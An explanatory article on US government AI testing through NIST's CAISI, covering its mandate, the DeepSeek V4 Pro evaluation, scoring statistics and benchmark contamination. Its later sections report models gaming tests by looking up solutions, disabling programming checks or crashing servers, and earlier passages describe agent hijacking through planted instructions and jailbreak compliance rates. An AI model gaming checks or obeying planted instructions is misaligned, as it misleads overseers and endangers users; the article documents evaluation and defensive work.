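# How Governments Test AI Models: NIST Evaluations, Real-World Test Beds and Legal Barriers to Safety Testing

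## Who tests AI models for governments, and what a test is

Governments test artificial intelligence (AI) models to learn what the models can do and whether they could help someone cause serious harm. A model is the software behind a product such as ChatGPT. It is trained on very large amounts of text and other data and produces answers, computer code or actions on request. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement agency within the Commerce Department, handles much of this work. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). NIST tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them, and its dependence on their consent affects what the tests can cover and who learns the results.

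### A measurement agency without regulatory power

NIST is one of the oldest physical science laboratories in the United States. The Commerce Department's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page gives its purpose as promoting innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. Much of its work consists of calibrating instruments, providing time services and selling reference materials, which are samples whose properties NIST scientists have carefully measured. Other laboratories check their equipment against these samples because a common standard reduces disputes over measurements.

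Its role in AI follows the same pattern. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), describes NIST as the agency responsible for developing voluntary AI standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks. NIST can publish a method for testing a model, but it cannot require developers to use it or fine those that refuse. The method becomes binding only when a body with other powers adopts it, such as a regulator applying an existing law or a purchasing office writing a contract. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, already has an agreement for NIST's AI centre to support evaluation at the purchasing stage.

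NIST came to test AI models partly because no federal agency had the job of approving general-purpose models, and partly because the companies were willing to cooperate. Under President Joe Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Companies are probably more willing to cooperate with an agency that cannot punish them than with a regulator, but they can also stop cooperating.

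### One centre, three names

The new division was the US AI Safety Institute, which the online reference entry *US AI Safety Institute* dates to 2023. Its staff drafted guidelines and joined their British counterparts in testing a model before its release. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the policy group ARI reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick explained the change in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre stayed inside NIST and continued to test models.

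The next change came from President Donald Trump, who had been complaining about the word "artificial" since July 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he announced that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" instead, and on 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434 to that effect. NIST last altered its general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, so the agency's website had begun to change by then.

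CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the same few weeks. The new name is very unlikely to predate the speech, because Trump was still polling the public on other names on 19 September. Journalists were using it by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The order of 29 September is the most likely reason for the change. CAISI is still the more convenient abbreviation under either name.

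In federal documents, "superintelligence" covers everything that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Wiley summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A NIST paper on "SI agents" is therefore about the sort of AI system that companies already build and sell. The term can mislead because it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

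### What the mandate covers and leaves out

The centre's present mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is nearly identical to the June 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI". It makes the centre industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, and sets six tasks. The centre is to write security guidelines for AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. It is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems, and coordinate testing with other departments. Finally, it must guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American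 dominance of international standards.

The mandate does not give CAISI the power to demand a model from an unwilling company, delay a release or order a repair, and it does not require the centre to publish. The evaluations that CAISI leads are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy fall outside its stated focus. The list of examples is open-ended, though, and CAISI has worked on other risks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISI issued with the two federal security agencies in October, deals with agents (models that carry out actions by operating other software) that take significant uninstructed actions against their operators' controls.

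Funding limits the centre more than wording does. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head. It makes up some of the shortfall by borrowing expertise. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described TRAINS, a taskforce chaired by CAISI that brings in specialists from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

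### What the AI Action Plan asks for

Much of CAISI's current programme comes from a White House document of 23 July 2025, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies, and NIST counts over 25 that name the agency itself. The recommendations put no duty on companies.

The plan's passage on evaluation, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that rigorous tests can define and measure how reliable an AI system is in regulated industries. It recommends that NIST publish guidelines for each federal agency to evaluate AI systems for its own work and for compliance with existing law. It also calls on NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies to develop the science of measuring AI systems, so that people know what a test score measures. CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers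 together at least twice a year, and a consortium is to work on shared techniques and metrics. NIST has since announced a consortium with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The plan also says that, over time, regulators should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which could give voluntary measurements legal weight without a new statute.

The plan also recommends that the Energy Department and NSF invest in test beds where researchers can pilot AI systems in secure, real-world settings, in fields such as farming, transport and healthcare. It calls for regulatory sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence", where firms could rapidly deploy and test AI tools if they shared their data and results. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would make these possible. Both ideas have a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one. The test beds are meant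 to help researchers bring prototypes to market, and the sandboxes appear in a chapter about the slow adoption of AI in large organisations.

The White House science office is to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI innovation and adoption, and the budget office is to work with agencies to revise or repeal those that do so unnecessarily. Neither instruction mentions the separate problem of rules that hinder safety testing.

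The plan has CAISI evaluate the most capable American models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers. The rationale is that America leads in AI, so adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers. Even an administration hostile to regulation can accept this reason for testing, which helps explain why the testing continued after CAISI's name changed in 2025.

### The vocabulary of testing

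An evaluation is a planned test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. As in a driving test, the examiner decides beforehand what to look for, sets the conditions and marks the result. For example, CAISI's staff wanted to find out how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent, such as by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. According to NIST, they built a replica of Google's office software from scratch for the test and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files.

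A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like a school exam in which all pupils answer the same questions and are marked with the same key. One example is DualChem, which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. Fixed questions make it possible to compare models, but they also allow a developer who has seen them to prepare for the test.

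Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model is released. The timing matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies if testers find a dangerous ability after release.

Test beds and regulatory sandboxes both let people try a system in something like real use. A test bed is a site or platform equipped for supervised trials under realistic conditions. A regulatory sandbox gives legal permission for a trial, often by waiving some rules for a time, much as a learner's permit lets a new driver use public roads without a full licence if a qualified driver sits alongside. A firm may need a test bed, a sandbox or both.

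Independent assessment is testing or auditing by a body that does not answer to the developer and has no stake in the result, much as a house buyer hires a surveyor instead of relying on the seller's word. A government tester does not automatically qualify. CAISI answers to no AI company, but its mandate includes promoting American technology, which gives it some interest in American models doing well. In October 2026 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials. Critics told the Associated Press that findings might be muted in deference to the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. A tester can be independent of the developer without being independent of the government of the day, or the reverse.

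### What a government can do with a result

The Associated Press report contrasts AI testing with car safety. One agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. In American AI policy these functions are separate, and it matters a great deal which one a test serves.

If a government publishes the result, buyers can act on it and other researchers can look for mistakes. The assessments that NIST lists for 2026 include those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all models from Chinese companies. NIST posted the GLM-5.3 assessment after the model came out in mid-August. Members of Congress began asking that month why CAISI had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre no longer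 published its research, which is too sweeping given the GLM-5.3 assessment.

A government can instead advise the developer in private. CAISI's agreements with AI companies provide for sharing results confidentially so that the companies can improve their safeguards (the refusal training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harm). Private advice can be franker and avoids showing attackers how to exploit a model, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it. Advice to the whole industry is public but no more binding. The October document on incidents sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government.

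Restricting a model's release is the strongest response, but CAISI's mandate doesn't allow it. In June 2026, the president issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which moved closer to such restrictions by providing for government review of the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities before their release. The order assigned this review to the Treasury and the security agencies.

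All of these responses depend on how much the test could show. A model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it too few attempts or the wrong tools. Security tests have a similar weakness, and NIST warned in its March briefing that benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand an attacker who adapts. Testers can run through a list of known attacks quickly. CAISI built a more laborious alternative, a program that tries many attacks, keeps and varies the most successful ones, and measures how much effort it takes to break a given model. Two honest testers might reach opposite verdicts on the same system if one had a few days and the other had a few months. Any government test of AI therefore raises the questions of what it established about the model or product and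 what the testers gave up by doing it faster.

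## The NIST evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release, but it can test a released open-weight model without permission. In April 2026 it tested one such model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks, and it published the results on 1 May. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the model as the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested, about eight months behind the best American models and usually cheaper than an American model of similar ability. The press reported the eight-month figure, which rests on several layers of calculation.

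### How CAISI ran the model

CAISI itself ran V4 Pro, on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including the longest reasoning before each answer. To rule out a faulty installation, which would make the model look worse than it is, CAISI gave it GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result that DeepSeek had reported.

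Some of the benchmarks require a long series of actions, such as inspecting a program, running commands and correcting mistakes. For these, CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI also capped the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at one million for two of the benchmarks and 500,000 for a third. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a later Chinese model, explains that the centre counts tokens the model writes in full and tokens it reads at a small fraction.

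CAISI tested the models with the same agent program and the same cap, so their scores can be compared with each other, but not with scores from elsewhere. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' results, probably because of its instructions, agent program and token limits.

### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. The two software tests were SWE-Bench Verified, in which the model repairs faults that users have reported in open-source programs, and PortBench, in which it rewrites a working command-line tool in another programming language.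 FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond cover physics, chemistry and biology. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles whose rule the model has to infer from a few examples. The three mathematics sets come from competitions for high-school students.

Two of the nine benchmarks were private. CAISI built PortBench and has not released its tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used and calls them "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

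| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | no result | 63% | 46% |
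| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by seven percentage points or less on six of the benchmarks, but by 33 or more on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro does better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets and on FrontierScience. The mathematics results are weak evidence of how frontier models compare, however, because all four models score at least 90%. OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is about one problem.

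The cyber figure for V4 Pro is less certain than the others because CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 problems and inferred the full score from those.

### One scale for all the models

CAISI calculated the overall scores in the bottom row using an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing. A pupil's exam mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory estimates the two together from all the pupils' right and wrong answers. A question counts as hard if only the best pupils get it right, and pupils who get hard questions right receive high ability scores. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. For the V4 Pro evaluation, it used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that it no longer reports separately.

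In the version that CAISI chose, each model has a single ability and each task a single difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. Every 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task, where "odds" means the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In symbols:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(ability − difficulty) / 200))

Take a model whose ability equals the difficulty of some task. The exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. With 400 more points the odds triple twice, from 1:1 to 9:1, and the chance rises to 90%. With 200 points fewer than at the start, the odds fall to 1:3 and the chance to 25%. (In its July report CAISI gave the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, so the factor of three is slightly rounded and the 90% is nearer to 91%.)

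On this scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5 is 460 points above it. For a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of completing, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. GPT-5.4 mini would have about a 43% chance, but its margin of error overlaps with V4 Pro's, so the two may be equally capable.

CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight and divided that weight equally among the benchmarks within a domain. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, therefore counted for more than any one of the three mathematics sets. This method sensibly stops a domain with many benchmarks from dominating the result, but it also lets a large gap on one test move the total considerably.

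The single ability score is a bigger simplification. Under the formula, a model with 199 more points should do better at everything, but Opus 4.6 does no better than V4 Pro at mathematics and much better at hacking. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. The 800 points are still an average over uneven abilities, and someone choosing a model for one kind of work would learn more from the separate rows.

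### From points to months

CAISI next plotted each model's overall score against its release date. In its July report, it counts a model as part of a country's frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from that country. It fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, which it treats as the first reasoning model. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model reaching it, shown as horizontal distance on the chart.

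The closest American match to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The gap between the two trend lines was also roughly eight months. This estimate describes past progress and does not predict that DeepSeek would need eight months to catch up with GPT-5.5. It also excludes models that companies in either country had not yet released to the public.

CAISI gave no margin of error for its eight-month estimate, but its scores are enough to estimate one roughly. GPT-5 scored about as high as V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5, released about eight months after GPT-5, scored 460 points higher. The American frontier was therefore rising by roughly 55 to 60 points a month, so V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error corresponds to about two weeks. Sampling error of this kind, which NIST covers in separate guidance, is a small part of the uncertainty, and the choice of benchmarks matters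 far more.

CAISI gave the size of the gap but did not say that it was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* went further, reporting that Chinese models were losing ground.

### The cost comparison

To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American model of similar quality and price. It excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI left out PortBench because its partial-credit scoring did not suit the method, and ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems.

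The comparison uses the cost of finishing a task, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, against OpenAI's $4.50. It charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 against $0.75), but only about a fifth as much for input that the system had already processed and stored. Agents reread their own history at every step, so the price of stored input can greatly affect the cost of running them.

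CAISI's cost comparison counted only tasks that both models solved. This compares the models on the same tasks, but it excludes the cost of failed attempts, which a customer would also have to pay.

### Objections to the result

Outsiders cannot rerun much of the evidence for the eight-month lag. Two of the three benchmarks with large gaps are private, and on the third CAISI partly estimated V4 Pro's score. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report gives only a short one, which explains the scoring without letting anyone check the tasks. The best defence of private tests is that public questions may appear in a model's training data, which inflates its score. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a separate foundation, so CAISI could not have designed it to DeepSeek's disadvantage. V4 Pro trails by about as much there as on PortBench, which makes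 it less likely that PortBench is simply a badly made test.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Six months of the supposed lag therefore depend on whose benchmarks are used. CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, whereas a developer can choose which results to report. Developers also choose the test conditions. The Chinese company Z.ai, for instance, reports on its model page for *GLM-5.3* (2026) that it ran one benchmark with a different agent program, a context of one million tokens and maximum effort, after removing some of the benchmark's original checks against cheating because they had raised false alarms. Each of these choices may have a good reason, but together they make the score hard to compare with one from CAISI.

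The public scores are not worthless, though, because CAISI's own table also shows V4 Pro close to the American models on most public tests.

The smaller gap fairly describes the model's performance on familiar kinds of problems, but the eight-month gap is a better guide to its performance on tasks its developers could not have prepared for, which is what a security agency most needs to know.

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which doesn't help a buyer decide whether GPT-5.5 is worth its higher price. The quality filter relied on public benchmarks, where V4 Pro does best, so it may also have excluded cheap American models that match V4 Pro's overall ability. In CAISI's favour, the two models have similar overall scores, and comparing V4 Pro with a much stronger model would have mixed up price with ability. CAISI used the developers' list prices, although anyone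 can run V4 Pro on their own machines at a different cost.

The last objection concerns CAISI's impartiality. According to NIST, CAISI's areas of focus include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI also described a later model less favorably than its scores justified. In December 2025 it called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Yet on one of the two cyber benchmarks the score had risen from 36.7 to 50.5, and on one of the two mathematics sets Kimi K2 Thinking beat every American model in the table.

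However, CAISI has also published results that favor DeepSeek, such as its finding that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American comparator. The May page also carries no statement from the secretary. UK AISI's results offer some outside support for CAISI's measurements. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI had reached the same conclusion about the model's cyber abilities. Britain is an American ally and so not a neutral judge, but it used its own tests. CAISI's measurements therefore deserve more trust than the language used to describe them.

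### What CAISI added and dropped

The V4 Pro evaluation was narrower than CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's earlier models. It covered capability and cost but left out security, censorship and adoption.

| Evaluation | Capability | Cost | Hijacking and safeguards | Censorship | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
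| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | yes | no | yes | no | no |

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. By May 2026 DeepSeek had the cost advantage, at least against the one model used for comparison. In the 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

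The 2025 evaluations also measured censorship. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points on average, compared with 7% in English and very low shares in Spanish and Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the effect. CAISI enlarged its set of questions between the two evaluations, so their scores are not directly comparable.

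Neither the V4 Pro evaluation nor the GLM-5.2 assessment includes a censorship measure, and CAISI gives no reason in either, although foreign influence is still part of its mandate. The measure was limited because it counted agreement with one party's claims but not with those of other governments. Without it, however, CAISI's published work does not show whether V4 Pro is more or less censored than its predecessors.

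CAISI resumed security tests with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. New attacks were harder to find through automated search than for other open-weight models, but easier than for closed American models. The safeguards against misuse were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone with the parameters can alter them to remove the refusals.

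CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The overall gap is two months smaller than V4 Pro's, but this does not show that China had gained two months, because the two estimates rest on different benchmarks. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, and added ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks. Small changes in procedure also affect scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than the gap between most of the models in the May table. Scores on the same scale can also rest on much less evidence. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one model's score comes from a single benchmark.

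CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after its release, and CAISI (2026) published the findings on 17 July, when the model had been publicly available for a month. Z.ai announced the successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August but chose to hold back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website to test it, and could not get GLM-5.3 that way until the public could too.

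## NIST's guidance on valid tests and its blind-data program

Most objections to the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation concern choices that every tester must make, such as which tasks to use, how to prompt the model and how much certainty to claim for the result. NIST published voluntary guidance on these choices in 2026. AI 800-2 covers running a benchmark, AI 800-3 covers analysing the scores, and SP 2400-801 covers experiments that measure how much a model helps people. In July NIST also opened a testing program that uses data that developers have not seen.

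### Running a benchmark

NIST released the first draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". A test is valid if it measures what the tester says it measures. NIST considers automated benchmarks, in which software marks the answers, particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, they work best on structured tasks with answers that a program can verify, and less well on subjective work or work that involves people.

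The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on AI testing, has since built on the draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) covers much the same steps for outside evaluators, some in more detail.

The tester begins by writing down what the results are for and which ability the test should measure. The ability has to be specific enough to test, such as answering graduate-level science questions rather than being "good at science". The purpose also affects which statistic to use. The network suggests average accuracy to show how a model usually performs and worst-case figures to assess a risk.

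The tester next chooses tasks by surveying existing benchmarks, reading some of the questions, and recording whether each benchmark measures the ability itself or only something related to it. Difficulty also matters, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. The three mathematics sets in the V4 Pro evaluation were close to that point. Automatic marking can draw testers towards abilities that a machine can easily score, so the network recommends comparing a sample of the machine's marks with human ones.

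The tester then chooses the settings, including the prompt, the reasoning effort, the tools and the number of attempts. These can change a score substantially. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Smith lists comparability between models, resemblance to real use and control of costs as the NIST draft's three principles for these choices. The principles often conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes the models easier to compare, but the prompt may suit one of them badly. The network's answer is to score all models in the same way and let the prompts differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do.

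Before the full run, the tester tries a few tasks to catch faults. During the run, they keep complete logs and record the model version, the company serving the model and every setting. A large difference from the developer's published scores may mean that the model is installed incorrectly, so CAISI compared V4 Pro's science score with DeepSeek's own.

In the last step, analysis and reporting, NIST wants testers to give a margin of error with each score and limit their claims to what the test covered. V4 Pro's 74% on SWE-Bench Verified is evidence of how well it repairs reported faults in open-source programs with CAISI's agent program and token cap, but weaker evidence of how well it designs new software. The network also recommends preregistration, in which the tester plans the experiments and drafts the report before starting work on the model. CAISI did part of this by choosing its benchmarks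 for V4 Pro in advance.

### From 100 tasks to tasks of that kind

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A teacher who tests a pupil on 100 French words, for example, usually wants to know about the pupil's French vocabulary as a whole. Generalized accuracy is harder to know, because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. AI testers often report a score without making clear which kind they mean.

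The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is roughly how far a score typically lands from the true figure through the luck of the sample. For a share p of correct answers on n tasks, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose that model A solves 60% of 100 tasks and model B solves 70%. The standard errors are 4.9 and 4.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.7 points, so the ten-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. With 400 tasks the standard error of the difference falls to 3.4 points and the same gap is about three standard errors, which luck would produce only about once in 350 comparisons. Researchers commonly want at least two. (This calculation treats the two scores as independent. If both models attempt the same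 tasks, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, and a task-by-task comparison usually gives a smaller error.)

Running 100 tasks four times gives less information than running 400 different tasks. If model A reliably solves the same 60 tasks, three more runs will produce the same 60 successes and no information about other tasks. Repetition removes only the error that comes from a model's inconsistency on a single task. The table assumes that this inconsistency accounts for half of the variance in each model's results and that differences between tasks account for the rest.

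| Test | Standard error of the difference | Ten-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, run once | 6.7 points | 1.5 |
| 100 tasks, run four times | 5.3 points | 1.9 |
| 400 tasks, run once | 3.4 points | 3.0 |

Those figures are for generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only these 100 questions, so the choice of questions adds no error, and four runs would bring the gap between A and B to about four standard errors. The tester could then be confident that B beats A on this test, but not that B is better at this kind of work. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of real models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

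For this reason, Keller and colleagues want analysts to state a statistical model, meaning an explicit set of assumptions about how the scores arose. Calculating a margin of error already requires assumptions, perhaps that the questions are a random sample and that success on one is unrelated to success on the next. If ten of the questions are about the same document, the second assumption is doubtful and the true margin is probably wider, but readers can object to the assumption only if the analyst has stated it.

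NIST researchers demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Like the item response theory behind CAISI's overall scores, these statistical models estimate ability and question difficulty together. They gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions the language models got wrong.

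An average score can hide differences in consistency. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models scored about 83% on both simple table problems and logical fallacies. Their results on any one table problem were more consistent from run to run, so a user who asked a table question twice would be less likely to get a right answer and then a wrong one. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the reliability of AI agents.

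### Contamination, cheating and missed abilities

A test result with a narrow margin of error can still be misleading if the model has already seen the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public, and a model that has trained on a test will probably do better on it than on new questions of the same kind. This problem, called contamination, remains in a larger test if the extra questions have also leaked. Keeping the questions or answers private solves it, but leaves outsiders with less to check, as with CAISI's PortBench.

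Models can also find the answers during a test. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST's *Background*, part of CAISI's work on cheating. CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to test and how the tester has built it. Whether the model "knew" it was breaking a rule does not matter, because the score is misleading either way and models that keep to the spirit of the instructions look worse by comparison.

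Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in December 2025, searched the centre's past tests for cheating by models. Some models had looked up solutions. Others had satisfied the automatic marker without doing the task, for example by disabling a check in a programming problem or crashing a server they were supposed to break into by a particular route. On two well-known benchmarks, each type of successful cheating they found appeared in at most 0.3% of logs. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known security flaws, the rate was 4.8%. These figures are lower bounds. The CVE-Bench rate is high enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models if one cheats more than the other.

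CAISI now runs its programming tests offline. Its cyber tests let models install software packages and visit approved sites, because human security researchers use such resources and a total ban could hide what a model can do in practice. An earlier rule against looking up any further information about a flaw appeared to rule out downloading the program's source code, a normal part of the job, so CAISI revised the rule to allow it.

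To find the remaining cases, CAISI has AI models read the transcripts and people check what they flag. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the AI reviewers became more accurate once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. But distributing a benchmark's solutions makes them more likely to end up in a model's training data. During the same review, CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so their scores came from different tests. The benchmark's instructions did not make clear whether to allow internet access, so CAISI learned of the difference only from the other evaluators' published transcripts.

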